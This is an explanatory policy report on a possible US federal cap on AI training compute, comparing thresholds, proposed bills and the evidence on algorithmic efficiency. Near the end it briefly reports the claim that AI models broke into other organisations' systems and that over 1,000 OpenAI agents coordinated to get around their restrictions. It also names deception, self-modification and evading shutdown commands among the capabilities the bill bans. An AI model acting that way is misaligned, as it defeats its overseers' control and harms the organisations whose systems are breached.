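# Could the United States cap AI training compute by federal law? The legal, practical and political case as of December 2026

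## What a cap on training compute is

A cap on training compute would make it illegal to train an AI model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. To train a model, a developer runs data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. "Compute" is the amount of calculation this takes. Training the most capable models has generally taken the most compute, so some people who want to slow AI development want the law to limit it.

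Whether a federal cap on training compute is viable depends on five different things. A cap is effective if limiting the number of operations used in training also limits what models can do. It is lawful if the President or Congress has the power to impose it and the Constitution does not forbid it. It is enforceable if the government can find a run above the limit and stop it. It survives foreign competition if developers abroad do not train the models that American developers are barred from training. It also has to be enacted, which for a statute requires votes in Congress and normally the President's signature.

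The legal, practical and political answers can differ. Congress might have full power to pass a cap but not want to. A cap might also pass, hold up in court and still achieve little, because developers keep learning to build equally capable models with fewer operations.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed over the whole training process. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate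 that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion per second. They prefer the word "operations" because training could one day move from floating-point to integer arithmetic. A cap that mentioned only floating-point operations would not cover training done in integers.

For a language model, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

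A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. To make its prediction for a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, so four more. (Some models switch on only part of their parameters for each token. For those, the formula takes the active part.)

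Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. On A100s, that is about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 16,000 chips running at top speed for twelve weeks. Real clusters run below top speed, so they need more chips or more time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

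The formula fits pre-training, the first large run over general data. Whoever drafts the rule must decide whether later stages also count towards the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds around 1% more compute (14% in the largest case they knew of), and because downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes re-measuring impractical. A recital in the EU's AI Act instead counts everything a developer does to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

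Counting only pre-training was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to justify now. In late 2024 researchers found ways to get large gains from post-training, the stages after the first run, by teaching models to reason at length. Most language models before then used about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months, a pace it did not expect to last much beyond a year. A developer that spends 0.9 × 10^26 operations on pre-training and then 1.1 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning would comply with a limit of 10^26 on pre-training, but would use twice the maximum if the same limit covered all training.

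If a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one. Epoch AI raises this question but does not settle it. Its own figures leave out the experiments that lead up to the final training run, although those take up much of a developer's research budget. A cap has to be more precise about what counts than a reporting rule does, because a company near a reporting threshold can file a report to be safe, while a company near a cap has to know whether it is about to break the law.

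### Four rules that can use the same number

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, for instance a model with a trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens, and the law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The law's rule for runs above that threshold determines what the developer must do.

Under a reporting threshold, the developer tells the government about the run and provides the information the rule requires, such as how it protects the finished model from theft. Training still starts on schedule, so the burden is paperwork and some loss of secrecy.

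A testing duty requires the developer to check the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and deal with what it finds. This may delay the release or change the product, but the developer can still perform all 2 × 10^26 operations.

Under a licensing system, a developer must obtain a licence before it starts training, much as a drug company needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new drug. The agency may refuse the licence or grant one for the full training run, with or without conditions. Starting without a licence is an offence.

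Under a cap, the developer cannot apply for permission to exceed the limit, so it can only make the run smaller. It could keep its trillion parameters and halve the training text to about 16.5 trillion tokens, or cut both parameters and text by roughly 30%. If the cap were 10^25 operations instead, the run would have to shrink twentyfold, to about 220 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens, for example.

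A licensing system and a cap can overlap in practice. If an agency refuses every application above a certain size, its licensing system works as a cap, and a cap that lets an official grant waivers is close to a licence. A bill's title is a poor guide to which one it contains, so it is more useful to check whether the bill leaves any lawful way to carry out the 2 × 10^26 run.

### The thresholds in force, and the one that is gone

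Governments have already written numbers of this kind into law:

| Rule | Line (operations) | What a developer above the line must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 | Notify the government of planned and ongoing training, report how it secures the model, share the results of adversarial tests | Revoked |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In force |
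| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish transparency reports with risk assessments, report incidents, respect whistleblower protections | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Broadly the same as in California | Takes effect January 2027 |

President Biden's order was the first of these, and President Trump revoked it on entering office. It also separately required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second, whatever their owners used them for. The European Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the duties follow from that presumption. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes the duties in the two state laws and notes that the federal government does not currently regulate the development of frontier models (those at or near the highest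 capability of their time).

California's legislature had earlier passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. To deal with models built on other models, the bill would have treated any covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model, with its own duties.

None of these rules is a cap, because a developer that meets its duties may train a model of any size. The number 10^25 has since appeared in a very different kind of proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026.

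### Where the frontier lies on this scale

When the White House chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, no known model had reached it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released that March, took about 2.1 × 10^25, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The first model above the threshold in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. It came out in February 2025, sixteen months after the White House chose the threshold.

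Epoch's fullest list of large models stops around the middle of 2025. It contains 33 models at or above 10^25, and Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22. Only two of the models with a numerical estimate are above 10^26: Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to about 80, so the figure of 30 is a weak guide to how many exist today. The upward trend is much more certain, and a 10^26 threshold that covered one company in early 2025 will soon cover a good part of the industry unless it is raised.

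In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, which is five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and someone had probably trained a larger model by September 2026. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would be near 2.5 × 10^27. One reason to distrust this extrapolation is that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, because the models with the most compute were not always the best. GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

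The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do not publish their training compute, so nobody outside the companies can check it. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, and the formula cannot be used without the number of parameters. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Even that many A100s, which are far slower than the chips OpenAI used, would pass 10^26 operations in a little over five weeks at full speed. Astra is therefore very probably above the American threshold, but how far above depends on the length of the run and how busy the chips were. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an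 estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but a company's total spending does not show how much went into any single model.

Outside estimates are rough even when more information is available. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's data, a "confident" estimate may be off by a factor of three in either direction, a "likely" one by ten and a "speculative" one by about thirty. Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal line, as GPT-4.5 shows. Epoch's list, working backwards from benchmark scores, puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below a line of 10^26. Epoch's later article on GPT-5 uses illustrative pre-training costs of $200 million for GPT-4.5 and about $500 million for Grok 4. If both companies got the same number of operations per dollar,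 GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26, which is above the line. An outsider cannot tell which side it fell on, though OpenAI presumably can.

### Why regulators chose compute

Despite this imprecision, compute has a great advantage as a legal measure, which is that a developer can estimate it at the planning stage from two numbers it has to choose anyway. Regulators would rather measure danger directly, through tests of what a model can do or estimates of the harm it might cause, and Heim and Koessler agree that such measures track risk better. But regulators can't test a finished model until someone has trained it, or count its users until someone has released it.

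Measurement is also fairly cheap and objective for anyone with access to the records. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. Most universities and small firms fall outside the scope of a cap because they can't afford large runs. Compute also loosely tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, though the link between those errors and practical abilities is less regular. A developer who stays under a threshold by using less compute will therefore usually end up with a weaker model, given the same methods.

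These arguments come from people defending thresholds, and only some of them apply to a cap. The timing argument applies fully, and is if anything stronger, because a ban is fair only if people can tell beforehand whether they are about to break it. The capability argument is weaker for a cap. Heim and Koessler and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* both treat compute as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Mistakes in such a filter do limited harm, because the developer of a harmless model loses only some time on reports and tests. A cap would prevent that model from being built, so no later test could show that it was harmless.

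Heim and Koessler do accept that precautionary measures can rest on compute alone, provided the measures can be removed later if they turn out to be unnecessary. Whether a cap could meet that condition depends on its design, above all on who has the power to raise it and what evidence they would need.

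## The caps that have been proposed

Published proposals would limit training runs to between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the lower figure, and no training run with a public estimate has reached the higher one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses 10^25 as the threshold for a temporary pause. Other American drafts use similar numbers but let developers train above them.

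### A high ceiling and a low one

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed the higher limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Under his proposal, nobody could train a model with more than 10^27 operations or run one at more than 10^20 operations per second. The speed limit is needed because a developer can get more out of a finished model by running it on more chips, which a limit on training alone would not prevent. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 320,000 A100 chips at top speed. A developer who used that many for training would reach the 10^27 limit in 116 days.

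When Aguirre published his proposed cap, it was slightly more than twice the compute used in the largest known training run, Grok-3's. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would reach the cap in about six months. Grok 4 used half the compute the cap allows, and larger undisclosed runs may well have exceeded it.

Aguirre's counting rules are the strictest of any proposal here. A model's training compute includes every computation that could have affected the finished model: preparing the data, pre-training and fine-tuning. If another AI model wrote some of the data, the compute that went into that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^26 operations on a large model, uses it to write training data, and then spends 3 × 10^26 on a smaller model that learns from that data. Each run is under the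 limit on its own, but under Aguirre's rules the smaller model counts as 1.1 × 10^27 and exceeds it. Trial models that people look at and throw away don't count.

This closes the gap around synthetic data, but it is hard to apply outside a single company. A developer that trains on a competitor's outputs does not know how much compute went into the competitor's model, and a developer that collects text from the web often can't tell which text a model wrote. A statute would need default values for both cases so that developers could calculate their totals.

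Aguirre also outlines how the United States might begin. The executive branch, citing national security, would tell companies based or doing business in the country to stop any new training run that might pass 10^27. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 with a federal agency, and chip makers would have to build in controls so that very large clusters work only under licence. The United States would meanwhile press other governments to take similar steps, and could lift its own pause if they refused.

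The lower limit comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has argued for many years that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and three co-authors, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor training above 10^22. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 for post-training, so that a developer could not avoid the ban by using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning on an existing model.

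The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations would let a developer train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion, using roughly six times the compute allowed. The draft would therefore forbid training new models even well below the frontier, although people could keep using existing ones. The low limit leaves a margin for better methods, which let developers do more with the same compute. The draft also bans research into such methods where it leads towards superintelligence.

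A low cap also requires governments to monitor many more computers. The draft would have them track clusters larger than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, chips about three times as fast as the A100. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at top speed to perform 10^24 operations, so smaller clusters are too slow to matter much. The limits would stay until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe, and the draft sets no end date. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Even if it did, Congress would probably have to pass a law to impose the limits on American companies.

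### Bills that attach duties to a number

Neither of the next two proposals sets a maximum. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The group's announcement, reproduced in *RTFB* (Zvi, 2024), presented it as a comprehensive framework for regulating advanced AI. The bill proposed a licensing system that sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, with training compute as one criterion, and required developers in the higher tiers to get a permit from a new federal agency.

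Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a lighter bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. Its text, published in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers any system trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the law by switching to integer arithmetic.

S. 2938 would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control or use by a foreign adversary. Developers would have to take part and, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack, give the department their code, training data, model weights and architecture details on request. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their systems, and the version of the bill on Congress.wiki sets a minimum fine of $1,000,000 a day for violations. The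 programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. During that time, the department would also gather evidence to help Congress decide whether to regulate more heavily, possibly through direct national intervention if AI approaches superintelligence.

Under this bill, a developer could start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on schedule, but would face pressure to comply when it released the model. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would be small for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, which is more than $100 million a day, so the fine would be less than 1% of that spending. The ban on deployment without compliance would matter more, if a court could enforce it by ordering a company to withdraw its product.

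The bill also makes its 10^26 figure hard to change. The Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Like a statute, such a resolution has to pass both chambers and normally needs the President's signature. This protects companies from an official who wants to widen the law on his own, but it also means the figure would probably stay in place for years, even if the technology changed.

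### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 with a one-page summary. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce a permanent ban and a temporary pause, of which only the pause depends on training compute.

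The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, and its wording changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, at first defined superintelligence to include any system with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, which the Orlando Advocate republished, instead describes an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". The second wording would no longer cover a system that is only about as good as people at many kinds of work. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

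The bill also bans systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced models without human input. The ban on precursor characteristics could be broader than the ban on superintelligence itself. Language models can already write convincing lies when asked, so a loose definition of "deceive" would make current products illegal whatever their size. A narrow definition might cover only models that deceive people on their own initiative.

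The House bill would pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which it generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that is not already on the market. The fullest press account of the compute rule is in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

A developer could perform 10^25 operations by running about a thousand A100s at top speed for a year. Epoch AI counted dozens of models that had reached that amount by mid-2025. During the pause, a developer could legally train a model only with less than about half the compute used for GPT-4.

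The new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, but the sponsors' summary and release don't say whether the Secretary may raise it, lower it or both, or what test would apply. Lowering it would help the rule keep up with methods that get the same ability from less compute. The Secretary could raise it to exempt models that turn out to be harmless, but an official who dislikes the pause could also raise it enough to end the pause in practice. At a threshold of 10^28, for example, probably no existing model would count as advanced. Unless the bill itself restricts the Secretary's choice, whoever holds the office would decide the size of the cap.

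The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has established the safety rules that the bill requires, but the bill sets no date for this. Congress would first have to fund the department, and the Senate would have to confirm a Secretary nominated by the President. The department would also have to write rules on a subject that no federal agency has regulated before. A literal reading of "fully staffed" might keep the pause in force forever, since few large agencies ever fill every post. A President could also prolong the pause by nominating people slowly, or shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules.

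The condition gives the AI companies a reason to want a working regulator, because they can't train new advanced models until one exists. It also penalizes them for delays they don't control. The law could avoid this by ending the pause on a set date unless Congress renews it, but opponents could then wait for that date.

**Approval afterwards.** Once the rules exist, developers would submit plans to the department before starting development and would need its final approval before releasing a system to the public. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, adds that the regime involves a federal charter and access for the regulator, and that companies would have to surrender banned technology for destruction. The department would also monitor advanced systems throughout their lifetimes for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to get around a shutdown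 command, and supervise the removal of any it finds.

**Penalties.** People who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors say the prison terms are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The penalties also apply to attempts to evade the rules.

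Recklessness generally means that a person knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. A developer that planned a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, knowing that its estimates are often 5% too low, would risk being found reckless. With penalties like these, most companies would stay well below the legal limit, so the effective limit might be closer to 8 or 9 × 10^24.

**Exemptions.** Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and its threshold excludes smaller models. The sponsors' summary and release mention no exemption for academic research, defence work or repairs to existing models. Such summaries are short, though, and the bill's definitions could still narrow a word like "modify".

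### Whether this is a cap

During the pause, a developer has no lawful way to carry out a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, so the bill meets the previous section's test for a cap. The developer cannot apply for permission, and the department that might later grant it does not yet exist. For that period, the bill caps training runs at just under 10^25 operations. It is stricter than a limit on training alone, since it also forbids changes to large models that developers finished before the law took effect.

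Once the pause ends, developers could carry out the same training runs, so a form of licensing would replace the cap. Everyone who has described the bill agrees that developers would need approval before releasing a model, but it is less clear whether they would need it before training one. Roll Call's account mentions only that they must submit a training plan. If the department can reject the plan, developers need a licence to train. If it can only comment, a company could spend a billion dollars training a model and then be refused approval to release it.

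The permanent ban on superintelligence depends on a system's capabilities and does not cap compute at any stage. A system that met the definition would be illegal even if trained with only 10^23 operations, while a 10^28-operation run that produced a mediocre model would not violate the ban.

| Proposal | Number (operations) | What counts | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Ban above 10^27 | All training stages, plus the compute behind AI-written data | US agencies first, then international bodies | US pause may end if other countries refuse to join |
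| MIRI draft | Ban above 10^24, monitoring above 10^22 | Training, with a separate limit of 10^23 on post-training | Governments in a coalition led by the US and China | When development no longer risks catastrophe |
| S. 2938 | Testing duties above 10^26 | Operations used to train the system | Department of Energy | After seven years, unless renewed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Ban at 10^25 and above, adjusted yearly | Operations used to train the system | Department of Artificial Intelligence | When the department has its staff and rules |

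The wording in the last two rows is unclear about whether post-training counts. If only pre-training counts, a company whose model is just below 10^25 could keep improving it indefinitely through post-training during the pause, and the pause would stop much less than its sponsors expect.

### Repairing a model that people already use

Suppose a company trained a model with 400 billion parameters, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and released it before the law passed. During the pause, a researcher finds that the model will explain how to make a dangerous virus more infectious if the question is phrased a certain way. The company wants to fine-tune the model on a billion tokens of examples that teach it to refuse. By the standard formula, this takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9, or 2.4 × 10^21, operations, less than a hundredth of 1% of the original training.

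On the face of it, the company may not do this. The model is above 10^25, the pause forbids anyone to modify or fine-tune such a model, and the ban has no minimum size. The company may apparently go on selling the faulty version, because the ban on deployment during the pause applies to unreleased systems. (The separate ban on models that help with biological weapons might force the company to withdraw it, depending on how that clause treats products already on the market.)

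The company could take the model off sale or replace it with one below the threshold. It could also add a filter that blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model, without changing the model's parameters. Whether the filter is lawful depends on the meaning of "system". S. 2938 defines an AI system as a particular "model, program, or tool". If the same definition applied here, a chatbot would be a tool, and adding a filter could count as modifying the system.

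The sponsors expect someone to remove dangerous capabilities from existing models, since they make this one of the department's tasks. But the company needs to remove them now, and there will be nobody to supervise the work until the department opens, which may take years.

Models that anyone can download raise the same problem for many more people. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is above the threshold, so a university that fine-tuned it to read medical records would be altering an advanced system, even though it could never afford to train one. California's SB 1047 handled this better because it had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which excluded small modifications.

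This looks like a drafting fault that Congress could correct without weakening the pause. The bill could allow changes to existing models up to a fixed amount of compute, as the MIRI draft does with its limit on post-training, and require the company to notify the government and test the result. If the limit were 10^23 operations, the repair above would use about 2% of it. The limit would have to apply to the combined changes to a model, or a company could split a large upgrade into a series of small repairs. Even a small allowance would be risky, because a little fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals or teach it a dangerous skill. That may be why the sponsors chose a complete ban.

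### Objections to the drafting

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of the AI industry, came out against the bill on the day of the announcement. He was responding to the summary, since the full text was not yet public, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that day. In Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and he has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023. He objects mainly to the permanent ban, which he considers too broad and which only another act of Congress could undo. (He also expects a ban by one country to leave the United States behind.)

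Marcus prefers wording that Aguirre posted at about the same time. It would let developers continue to build narrow tools and models well below the frontier. They could build more capable and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they could control them. This is a licence with a very high standard of proof and no numerical limit. Marcus likes it because it gives companies something to work towards, whereas a permanent ban gives them no reason to solve the safety problem. But somebody must decide what counts as high assurance, and an authority under pressure from industry might accept very little. A fixed limit on the number of operations would be cruder but much harder to dispute.

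Marcus's complaint that the bill is naive about benchmarks also applies to the version that was introduced. To show that a system exceeds humans in most domains, the department would need a list of domains, a test for each, and a decision about which humans to compare it with. A model might beat the average adult at nearly every written task and still lose to the best specialist in each. Marcus adds that authoritarians could exploit such rules. For example, a President could use a vague definition to shut down a company that had offended him and leave a friendlier competitor alone. The compute threshold is much harder to abuse in this way because both companies' totals are on record, although the Secretary's power to move it restores some of the risk.

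Marcus also thinks the bill focuses on hypothetical risks and neglects present ones. In response, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites recent cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, including one in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. These incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their current models, which supports the pause and the monitoring, but they are weaker support for a permanent ban on systems that nobody has built.

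Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

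Sanders told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be asleep at the wheel. His office also argues that the bill only holds companies to their own words, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said at some point that they would stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. Casar replies to those who favour voluntary commitments that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but not to Marcus, who also wants binding rules and a regulator and objects to a ban that no amount of safety evidence could lift.

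## Whether limiting training compute limits capability

A ban on large training runs is worth little unless smaller runs produce weaker models. The argument that they do has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
2. Developers have no cheaper substitute for compute that closes the gap quickly.
3. A ceiling on training compute therefore holds capability down.

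There is strong evidence that more compute makes models more capable. But developers keep learning to get the same capability from less compute, which weakens a cap. Estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 per year.

### How closely capability follows compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the estimated training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting for developer and release date, it found that ten times the compute multiplied the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that answers half the questions correctly would get about 69% right with ten times the compute and 83% with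 a hundred times.

Compute is a much poorer guide to any single model's score. It explains 32% of the differences in score across the whole set, and 45% among the major developers' models. Much of the rest comes from the developer's skill and the peculiarities of each model. But compute accounts for most of the performance of the top models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of the best model in the first year of their data to compute, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best at the end. These higher figures matter more here because a cap would target the top models, but they come from a period when developers were only beginning to train models to reason at length.

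*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Each tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score by roughly the same amount. That amount is about 0.39 points, judging by three families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained at several sizes using the same methods.

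Training Grok 4 took about fifty times the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders-Casar pause begins. Cutting compute fiftyfold lowers capability by 0.66 points on this scale, a little more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Leading models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year. If methods did not improve, the pause would set developers back by more than a year and keep them at that level.

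### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers measure improvements in training methods by how much they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that compute falls by a factor of 6 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods improve leading models each year by as much as a sixfold increase in training compute would. They first used the Llama families to work out how much capability extra compute adds. For every other model, they subtracted the capability explained by its compute and used the remainder to measure the quality of its methods. Among leading models, this measure rose by about 0.3 points a year, a gain that would take about six times as much compute to achieve through compute alone. The result depends heavily on the first step.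 The estimate is 4 times a year when based on the Llama 2 models and 20 when based on the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range runs from 1, which means no gain, to 50.

These figures also suggest that capping training compute at the current frontier would slow progress but not stop it. If better methods supply 0.3 of the 0.55 points that leading models gain each year, freezing compute would cut the pace by a little under half, which would be a large effect for one law.

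Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the research, including a well-known 2024 estimate of threefold a year that covers only pre-training up to 2023. Epoch's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The author says the guess might be different on another day.

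The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, and measured how quickly that amount fell. The median across levels was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, which casts doubt on the method.

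A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had distorted the result, because they used a lot of compute for their ability and made later models look efficient by comparison. Without those two models, the average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. As a simpler check, the analysis compares two models in Alibaba's Qwen series released seven and a half months apart, and the newer one did better with about a tenth of the compute. MIRI's overall estimate is 20× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

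### How long a fixed number lasts

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, it takes log N ÷ log g years to fall by a factor of N. At g = 6, a tenfold fall takes 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3 years. The last column of this table shows how low a cap that began at 10^25 would have to be two years later to prevent the same capabilities.

| Gain per year | Years for a tenfold fall | Years for a fiftyfold fall | Cap needed after two years (operations) |
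|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Grok 4 was released in July 2025. If the compute needed to match it falls 6-fold a year, a developer could do so with a run just under 10^25 operations in about September 2027, or around the end of 2026 if it falls 16-fold a year. A more skilful developer would match it sooner if xAI used its compute wastefully, as MIRI's critic believes it did with Grok 3. A fixed cap therefore delays any given ability by perhaps one to four years, and by less if the cap is closer to the frontier.

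A cap might also slow the efficiency gains. All these rates come from years in which developers were rapidly increasing their compute, and some methods help mainly in large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The smaller refinements they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. When they projected their results to the training runs of 2023, the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

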